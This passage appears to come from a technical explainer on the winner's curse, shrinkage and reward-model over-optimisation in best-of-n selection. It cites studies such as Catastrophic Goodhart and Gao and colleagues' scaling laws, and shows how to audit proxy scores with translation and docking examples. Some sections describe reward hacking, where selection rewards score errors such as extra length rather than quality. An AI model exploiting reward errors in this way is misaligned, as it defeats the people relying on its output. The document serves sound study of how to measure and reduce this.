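| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 |

When r is 0.5, half of the top score reflects quality and half reflects luck, whatever n is. The winner's curse and the quality of the chosen answer therefore both increase with n. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 nearly doubles the amount by which the score overstates quality, from 0.88 to 1.62, and also nearly doubles the real gain in quality.

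However, each tenfold increase in n raises the expected top score by less than the one before. The expected top score never exceeds √(2 ln n), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can still help when scores correlate only weakly with quality among the best answers. With r at 0.5, picking the top scorer out of 100 answers, instead of a random one from the top ten, raises expected quality by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, because the top scorer is well ahead of the rest of the top ten.

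### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their proof assumes only that each option's estimate is right on average; the estimates need not follow a bell curve. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero. So the chosen option's average error is at least zero, and it is positive whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

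The curse is smaller when the options differ more in value. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose values were evenly spaced, with estimates that had a standard deviation of 1. In a 2007 correction, they reported that the overstatement falls from 0.85 when the options are equally good to 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two.) Across the same three cases, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 92%.

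Errors that all the options share do less harm than independent errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount therefore still chooses correctly among them.

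Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew about the options beforehand. Suppose a score s is the answer's quality q plus an independent error, that both follow bell curves, and that answers to this prompt have an average quality of μ. The best estimate of an answer's quality is then

$$E[q \mid s] = \mu + \lambda\,(s-\mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

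Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average. The factor λ is the score's reliability and equals r² rather than r, because scores and quality are now in the same units and error makes the scores more spread out than quality. With r at 0.5, an answer that scores 4 points above average is probably only 1 point better than average. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), without shrinkage the best of n scores overstates quality by √(V(1 − λ)) times the expected top score in the table, where V is the variance of the error.

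As with the translation metric, shrinkage doesn't change the choice if every score is equally reliable, but it can if some scores are noisier than others. If an answer scores 3 above average with a reliability of 0.4, its expected quality is 1.2 above average. It should rank below an answer that scores 2 above average with a reliability of 0.8, whose expected quality is 1.6 above average. Choosing by raw score favours the noisier options. *Decision System Engineering* gives the extreme case of ten bidders for the same item, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

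*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing by the shrunken estimates removes the bias and gives decisions at least as good on average as choosing by the raw ones. Both results require the right prior, meaning the right beliefs about how quality varies, held before seeing the scores. Someone who assumes a wider spread of quality than there really is will shrink the estimates too little, and some of the bias will remain.

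The alternative is to choose the winner with one set of estimates and judge it with a second, independent set. For best-of-n, that means asking people to rate the chosen answers. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor substitute, because it has probably learned some of the same errors. Even specialists often neglect this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers on data-driven decisions and found that 53 of 55 had estimated the benefits with a method known to be subject to the winner's curse.

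The bias can be larger when people also require a measured improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose changes to an AI system and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e, and the test has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of e. The change will appear helpful about one time in six. In those cases, the test overstates its value by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

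### When more selection lowers quality

If reward scores and answer quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, even weakly, the average quality of the chosen answer keeps rising with the number of answers sampled. It can level off or fall only if the errors in the scores follow some other pattern.

The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the score adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.73, so r is 0.5. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example.

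| Score above average | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |

The two scores have the same correlation with quality over all answers, and the heavy-tailed one tracks quality better at moderate scores. But with 1,000 answers, its highest scorer has an expected quality of only about 0.35, compared with 1.62 under normal errors. A very high score usually comes from both good quality and a large positive error when errors are normal, but when they are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer.

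Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the selection of answers that score above a threshold. They prove that the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises if error and quality are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. They also prove that expected quality grows without limit if error and quality are independent, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit.

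Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

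The other possibility is that the errors depend on the answer's quality or on some feature that selection can find. Errors then need not be heavy-tailed to cause trouble. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. On answers within one standard deviation of average, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores still belong to ordinary answers. Expected quality can then never climb much above 1, however large n is. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the ordinary answers.)

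If the reward model's scores have the largest errors on the worst answers, choosing the highest-scoring answer can be worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which maximizing the proxy score drives the goal to its minimum.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on a proxy that true quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. They could not afford human ratings for so many answers, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then chose answers with a proxy and scored the chosen answers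 with the gold model.

They expressed the strength of selection as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

so d is 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000. The gold score, set to zero for an unselected answer, followed the curve

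$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could go further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

In the normal case, the expected top score is almost proportional to d (about 1.31d for 16 answers and 1.33d for 1,000), so quality would rise almost linearly with d and β would be close to zero. The α term already includes ordinary regression to the mean. The β term measures an additional loss, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

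The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at about 150 answers, the chosen answer would be no better than a random one at about 24 million. So best-of-n with a modest n is fairly unlikely to lose all its gain over a random choice, even with an imperfect proxy. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, and Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with that method.

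Heavy tails probably did not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues found. When Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They suggest that the decline came instead from errors that depend on quality. The evidence is indirect, because they examined the scores and not the errors, and used a different reward model. But a few million more answers of the same kind would be unlikely to include any with enormous scores.

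Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much further one can select with more training data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied each to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece, and recorded the gold score at the best value of n. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and 80.3% for a line in √M.

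Either way, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain, assuming that the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The limit depends on whichever is smaller, the strength of selection or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the strength of selection exceeds that logarithm, selecting harder does not raise the limit.

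In their theory, it need not hurt either. The proxy they construct scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. This is shrinkage again, so the scores are right on average even for the chosen answers. A real reward model has no such guarantee, so some methods try to limit the damage directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* analyses pessimistic selection, which marks down answers with uncertain scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for the setting it studies, that true quality has at most one peak as n grows, and uses a sample of true ratings to find that peak.

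### Excellent answers and merely good ones

As n grows, the choice depends increasingly on the top of the reward model's scale. With 16 answers, the chosen one is in the top tenth of the score distribution 81% of the time, and with 50 answers, 99.5% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, therefore argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from reward models that cannot tell excellent answers from great ones. Assuming that the score depends on quality alone, they calculate that a reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly gives close to the best possible results under moderately strong optimisation, even if it misgrades all the others.

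The assumption that a model ranks the top 10% correctly also implies that it keeps bad answers out of that group. If a model identified the best tenth perfectly but ranked it in reverse order, extreme selection would choose answers at about the 90th percentile, which is disappointing but not a collapse. Serious failures require poor answers to get top scores, as with the untrained networks that synflow overrated.

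In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, or weighted checklist, for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which items each answer satisfied. The first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's direct preferences on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. The second figure may be below 50% because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two good answers can easily satisfy the same items. The stronger model's answers may also have been closer in quality, which would lower the agreement for any judge.

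Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add checklist items that distinguished them. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose by 8.9 points, to 49.2%, but agreement on the weaker model's rose by only 2.7 points. A language model trained with a version of these checklists based on more varied answers won 34.4% of health comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the first checklists. Its quality also took longer to start declining during training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its biases, but the trained model's score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a separate medical test built from experts' criteria.

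Sometimes no answer stands out from the rest. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the leading reward models agree with people's preferences on 94% of one standard benchmark and 84% of its successor, but argues that they are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. In best-of-n, this inflates the winning score, as in Smith and Winkler's example of three equal options, but doesn't reduce quality, since any of those answers would do. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the language model can learn to produce whatever feature earned the higher score.

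Benchmarks increasingly test whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers. *RMGAP* (2026) uses groups of four as well as the usual pairs. Groups of four are harder because the model fails if it scores any of the other three answers above the best one. If its errors were independent and normally distributed, a model that scores the better answer higher in 80% of pairs would pick the best answer in about 61% of groups of four.

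*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their best-of-n results. Each model chose from 16 answers per prompt, on tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the performance of the chosen answers. This result is much more encouraging than that of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of language models optimised against it.

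However, the 0.87 correlation comes from reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, and most developers choose among the top scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top tenth should be about 0.59. That group has only 11 models, so an observed correlation anywhere between about 0 and 0.9 would be unsurprising. The benchmark is useful for ruling out poor reward models, but a small lead near the top is weak evidence that a model will choose better answers.

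A reward model that ranks answers well within each prompt can still fail when developers use it to select training data from many prompts. An error shared by every answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers rank against each other, but it can change how they rank against answers to other prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) test this in *Poolwise* by keeping a fixed share of a large pool, such as the top 30% by score, and checking the quality of that set with separate ratings. In one set of experiments, the reward model with the best accuracy within prompts selected a worse set than a model also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

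## How to test a score among the best candidates

Suppose the team with a thousand translations asks people to rate some of the hundred with the highest metric scores. The metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.9 across the whole thousand, but it is 0.2 in this sample. The narrower spread of scores should have lowered it only to about 0.65. The rest of the drop may be due to chance, or the metric may work less well on good translations. A few dozen more ratings can be enough to distinguish a severe fault from chance, but detecting a milder one takes many more.

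### The correlation to expect

The team first needs to know what an unchanged metric would have produced. The range-restriction formula gives a quick answer, with u computed from the finalists' actual scores. A simulation takes a little longer but also shows how far the result could vary by chance:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts ratings from metric scores in the full pool, and keep the residuals.
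2. Give each finalist an invented rating, equal to the line's prediction for its score plus a randomly chosen residual.
3. Compute the correlation between the finalists' scores and their invented ratings.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times with new residuals.

The average result is the correlation to expect from the narrower spread, and the middle 95% of results shows how much it could vary by chance. With 12 finalists, that range is about 0.12 to 0.89, so the narrower spread and chance are enough to explain an observed 0.2. With 50 finalists, the range is 0.45 to 0.79, and 0.2 would be evidence of a real problem.

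These steps assume that the team picked its finalists by metric score alone. If people's opinions also played a part, the team should simulate ratings for all thousand translations, repeat the selection on the simulated data, and correlate the metric scores with the simulated ratings among the translations that remain.

The expected correlation in the top tenth is uncertain. If the 0.9 came from only 40 rated translations, the true value could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.95, which would put the expected correlation in the top tenth between 0.50 and 0.77. Fitting the line without the finalists also helps, because a fault at the top would otherwise shift the line towards their results and look smaller than it is.

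### Slope and scatter in each score band

If the correlation is lower than expected, the team can look for what has changed by sorting the rated translations into bands by metric score, fitting a separate line in each band, and comparing the slopes and the spread of the residuals. Selection on the metric changes neither, so in the running example every band should have a slope of about 0.9 and a residual spread of about 0.44.

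A flatter slope or wider residuals in the top band suggest a real change in how the metric behaves there. But residuals would also widen if raters were less consistent about good translations, so the team needs some repeated ratings in each band before it attributes wider residuals to the metric.

The bands have to follow the metric's scores, because sorting by human rating would flatten the slopes by itself.

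### How many candidates to judge

Fisher's transformation of a correlation r into a value z also gives the number of candidates needed to tell one correlation from another:

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z_1-z_2}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For an expected correlation of 0.65 and a true one of 0.2, the z values are 0.775 and 0.203. Dividing the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 by the difference between the z values gives 4.89. Its square is 23.9, and adding 3 and rounding up gives n = 27.

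A fall to 0.2 is a drastic failure, however. The slope would have to drop to about a quarter of its normal value. Milder faults take more candidates, though fewer if the team tests the slope or the scatter directly:

| Change in the top tenth | Correlation | Needed, testing the correlation | Needed, testing slope or scatter | Chance of detection with 12, testing the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
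| Slope falls to a quarter | 0.20 | 27 | 21 | 40% |
| Slope halves | 0.39 | 63 | 46 | 19% |
| Scatter grows by half | 0.49 | 141 | 25 | 11% |

(The figures assume bell-shaped residuals and a slope and scatter already known precisely for the other bands.)

Testing the scatter directly takes less than a fifth as many candidates as testing the correlation, because the correlation also depends on other things. To measure the slope, the team can judge even fewer candidates by choosing only the highest and lowest scorers in the top band, since the slope is easier to measure when the scores are more spread out.

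With a dozen systems, a test would miss even the drastic failure more often than not. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine systems and reports that Kendall's tau for two word-matching metrics rose from 0.67 in one test condition to 0.89 in another. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the rise means the metrics ordered only four more pairs correctly, 34 instead of 30. The paper warns that its correlations are sensitive to noise and relies on patterns across conditions instead.

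If a contest has a dozen strong systems in each of several language pairs, its organisers can pool the pairs. They would compute an expected correlation for each pair from its own spread, then average the differences between observed and expected z. Pooling six language pairs with 12 systems each would raise the chance of detecting a halved slope from 19% to about 76% if the results were independent, but they seldom are entirely, because the same developers enter many language pairs.

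### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

Errors in human ratings limit how well any proxy can correlate with them, just as noise between training runs does for network designs. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same candidates. If two groups of people rate the same translations and their scores correlate at 0.64, the ceiling for a proxy's correlation with either group's scores is 0.8.

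Averaging over more raters increases reliability. If one rater's scores have reliability R₁, the average of k raters has

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses ratings from 80 people who all scored the same 140 samples of second-language speech. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was 0.371, so even a perfect automatic scorer would correlate at only about 0.61 with one rater. This calculated ceiling rises to 0.80 against the average of three raters and 0.99 against the average of all 80.

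The ceiling on a score's correlation with the ratings is lower among the best candidates, because the true differences between them are smaller while the raters' errors stay the same size. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.9 in the full pool, and the standard deviation of true quality is half as large among the finalists. Reliability then falls to 0.69 and the ceiling falls from 0.95 to 0.83, so the repeated ratings used to estimate the ceiling have to come from the finalists. In 2025, WMT's Chinese raters agreed with one another at only 0.23 on single passages, so the ceiling against any one of them was about 0.48.

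Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the correlation with true quality, so an observed 0.5 under a ceiling of 0.83 becomes 0.60. The team should correct both sides of a comparison or neither. The expected 0.65 already allows for rating errors, which are part of the residuals, so it should be compared with the uncorrected correlation, provided the finalists' ratings are as reliable as the ones behind the original 0.9. If both groups of raters make the same mistake, for instance because they all read the same poor reference, their agreement will make the estimated ceiling too high.

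Another check is to treat a second group of people like a metric. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) took one set of human ratings from each of several translation contests as the standard and scored other sets against it. They used only passages that they could divide between separate groups of raters, because a rater who contributed to both sets would inflate the agreement. On English–German systems from 2022, the metric MetricX-23-QE-XXL scored 94.9% on soft pairwise accuracy, while two other groups of expert raters scored 94.5% and 92.6%. On English–Spanish systems from 2024, the best metric scored 86.1% and a human group using a quicker rating method scored 80.1%.

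A metric can beat a second human group and still be below the ceiling. The second group also makes errors, so its correlation with the first group equals the reliability, which is 0.69 in the example above. A perfect metric could reach 0.83. Proietti and colleagues are also wary of calling these results human parity. A metric may only be matching the habits of the raters who set the standard. The English–Spanish test may also have been too easy, since a control metric that measures only fluency did about as well as the human group.

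### When the finalists are nearly equal

Human ratings of two systems should favour the better one on average, but a limited sample of ratings is noisy. A metric's ranking of the two systems barely changes with more text, so scoring more text may not correct a wrong ranking. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, worked out when the metric is the better guide. Over 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore identified the better system about as reliably as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. A team that can collect only 100 judgements for each finalist might therefore do better to rely on a good metric than on its own ratings.

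That result is an average over close and distant pairs. In a very close pair, a small human sample is little better than a coin toss. A metric will not be very accurate on such a pair either, but it can still beat the human sample.

Noisy human ratings don't fully explain why metrics disagree with them, though. Wei and Jia estimate that a scorer that always picked the better system would still contradict the human verdict on about 5% of pairs. BERTScore contradicted it on 10.2% and BLEU on 14.1%, and they attribute 8.6 and 12.7 percentage points of this, respectively, to the metrics' own biases. They assume that the human raters are unbiased, but professional linguists and crowd workers sometimes rank systems differently.

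They also calculated that distinguishing two systems 1 point apart on a 100-point scale with about 90% accuracy takes at least 10,000 judgements, even if raters score every sentence without error. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a 3-point difference would take roughly 1,100. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

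If people's ratings of the finalists do not differ significantly, a poor correlation between those ratings and the metric is not evidence against the metric. The team can collect more judgements, or call the finalists tied and choose by price or speed. It should not use the metric to break the tie just because the metric's scores differ significantly. BERTScore showed a significant difference for more than half of the pairs on which human ratings showed none, but significance here means only that the metric would probably rank the pair the same way on new text, and that ranking could still be wrong.

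### An audit across the whole range

Most of these checks need ratings of both low- and high-scoring candidates, which teams that choose by a proxy seldom have. They can collect these ratings with an audit, a cheaper version of the wartime flight-school experiment. The team divides the candidates into bands by proxy score and draws some at random from every band, with extra ones from the top. The sample should exclude any candidates used to train or tune the proxy. People then rate the sampled candidates in mixed order, without seeing their scores.

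Oversampling the top gives more precision where the choice will fall, but it distorts any figure for the whole pool unless the team weights the results. In this invented example, it judges 100 of a thousand translations:

| Score band | Translations | Judged | Each one stands for | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Middle | 400 | 30 | 13.3 | 50% |
| Bottom | 500 | 30 | 16.7 | 20% |

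Weighting each judged translation by the number it stands for gives an estimate that 38% of the pool is acceptable, whereas counting them all equally would give 53%. The full-pool correlation needs the same weights, but the slopes and residuals within each band don't.

Language models used as judges also need separate treatment in each band because their error rates can differ between bands. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects a judge's verdicts for its rates of false positives and false negatives, and allows those rates to differ between regions of the output. A single pair of error rates, measured mostly on easy cases, would give the wrong correction for the finalists.

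Human ratings that helped to pick the winner also tend to overstate its quality (the winner's curse), so the team needs new ratings to estimate how good it is. If ten finalists were equally good and their average ratings had typical errors of 2 points, the winner's rating would overstate its quality by about 3 points on average.

### What docking researchers found

Drug researchers have run audits like this on docking, in which a program fits a digital model of a molecule into a protein's structure and scores the fit. The score is a proxy for whether the real molecule binds, which has to be tested in a laboratory. Most screens test only a few dozen molecules, all with top scores.

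Researchers docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain, and had 549 of them made and tested. They chose most of these from across 12 bands of docking score. In the best bands, between 22% and 26% of the tested molecules bound to the receptor. The rate fell to 12% in the middle of the range and to zero among molecules with poor scores.

Testing only the best bands would have shown a flat hit rate of about 24%, and the score might have seemed useless, even though it was very good at separating plausible molecules from hopeless ones. The hit rate may not actually be flat across the best bands, because a rate of 24% among 50 molecules has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate slope.

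The researchers then multiplied the hit rate at each score by the number of molecules in the library with that score, the same weighting as in the table above. This gave an estimate of 453,000 binders, with a 95% range of 188,000 to 1,035,000. Applying the raw hit rate of 22% among the 549 to the whole library would have given about 30 million.

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 of the molecules. When they drew smaller samples from those 1,521, the hit rate became stable only once a sample had several hundred molecules. Their earlier screen against the same enzyme had tested 44 molecules and found five that worked, a hit rate of 11%, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 24%. The larger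 screen's hit rate was twice as high, which is still within that range, so chance could explain the difference. Similarly, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* calls a comparison screen with 34 tested molecules underpowered.

The top band tested also has to be as narrow as the group that will actually be selected. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against another receptor, nearly all of the 100 best scorers ranked that high because the program had modelled their chemical form incorrectly. Such errors were rare below the top 100,000. Someone planning to order the 100 best would therefore almost certainly have missed the problem by auditing the top 1%, or 13 million molecules.

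### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Narrow spread | Few or noisy ratings | Real fault at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| More judgements | Little effect | Helps | Reveals it |
| Harder test items | Helps | Helps, if ratings stay consistent | No effect |
| Second, independent proxy | Helps | No effect | Helps, if it does not share the fault |
| Retraining on top candidates | Helps if the proxy improves | No effect | Helps |
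| Proxy shortlist, human choice | Helps | Needs enough ratings | Helps, if good candidates reach the list |

More judgements are the right remedy when the team doesn't yet know whether there is a problem. How people make them also matters. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators agreed more with each other when they saw two translations side by side. A person who rates translations separately may mark a mistake in one and overlook the same mistake in the other.

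A metric can also reduce the number of judgements needed without replacing them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference to pairs of translation systems. It takes the metric's estimate of one system's lead over many unjudged sentences and corrects it with a smaller judged set:

$$\text{lead} = \lambda M_{\text{unjudged}} + \left(H_{\text{judged}} - \lambda M_{\text{judged}}\right)$$

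M is the average lead according to the metric, H is the average lead according to people, and λ sets the metric's weight. Suppose λ is 1 and the metric gives system A a lead of 2 points on the unjudged sentences. On the judged ones, the metric gives A a lead of 2.5 points, but people give it only 1. The metric overstates A's lead there by 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points.

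For a fixed λ, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the metric is. With the best λ and many unjudged sentences, the share of human judgements saved is the square of the correlation across sentences between the metric's score differences and people's. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the judgements, and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half.

In tests on WMT data, 95% intervals calculated from the GEMBA metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. When few sentences have been judged, the usual significance test can produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a more reliable test that randomly flips the signs of the differences. They also recommend judging both systems on the same sentences. Using different sentences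 increased the variance of a purely human comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the data set.

If narrow spread fully explains why the metric's correlation with human ratings is only 0.65 among the top hundred translations, collecting more judgements will only confirm that figure. The team then needs either harder texts, which may also increase the metric's errors, or more information about each finalist. Suppose it adds a second metric that is just as accurate as the first and makes unrelated errors. Among the same hundred translations, the new metric would correlate at 0.76 with human ratings, because nobody has selected on it directly. The best combination of the two would reach 0.82. The gain would normally be smaller because real metrics share many of their errors, as Mathur and colleagues found with BLEU and competing metrics.

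A second proxy can also filter out candidates whose scores come from an error. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with a different method and marked as suspects those on which the two methods disagreed unusually. The researchers then tested 128 high-ranking molecules against AmpC. None of the 39 suspects worked, while 57% of the other 89 did. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), another second method caught at most 24 of the 39 suspects and wrongly flagged nine molecules that bind. A slower, more detailed simulation caught 37 and flagged none of the true binders.

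Retraining on top candidates is worthwhile once the slopes or residuals have shown a real fault. Giving the best network designs more weight in training improved selection at the top, and so did adding checklist items that separate excellent answers. The training set still needs some poor candidates, or the proxy may stop rejecting them. The team also has to repeat the audit with new candidates, because the retrained proxy will give its highest scores to different candidates and may overrate them for new reasons.

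The simplest method is to use the proxy to make a shortlist and have people make the final choice. The list should be longer when the proxy's correlation with quality in the full pool is weaker. With a correlation of 0.9, the ten highest scorers out of a thousand will include the truly best translation about 85% of the time, and the top hundred will almost always include it. With a correlation of 0.5, the top ten will include it only about 20% of the time and the top hundred about 65%.

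Human judgment may add less at this stage than people expect. In the D4 screen, experts looked through the thousand best-ranked groups of molecules and chose 124 molecules that seemed to fit well. About 24% of these bound, roughly the same rate as for 114 molecules that the researchers took from the same ranks by score alone. Of the molecules that bound, 44% of the experts' choices were strong binders, compared with 27% of those chosen by score, but with only about 30 binders in each group, that difference could be due to chance.
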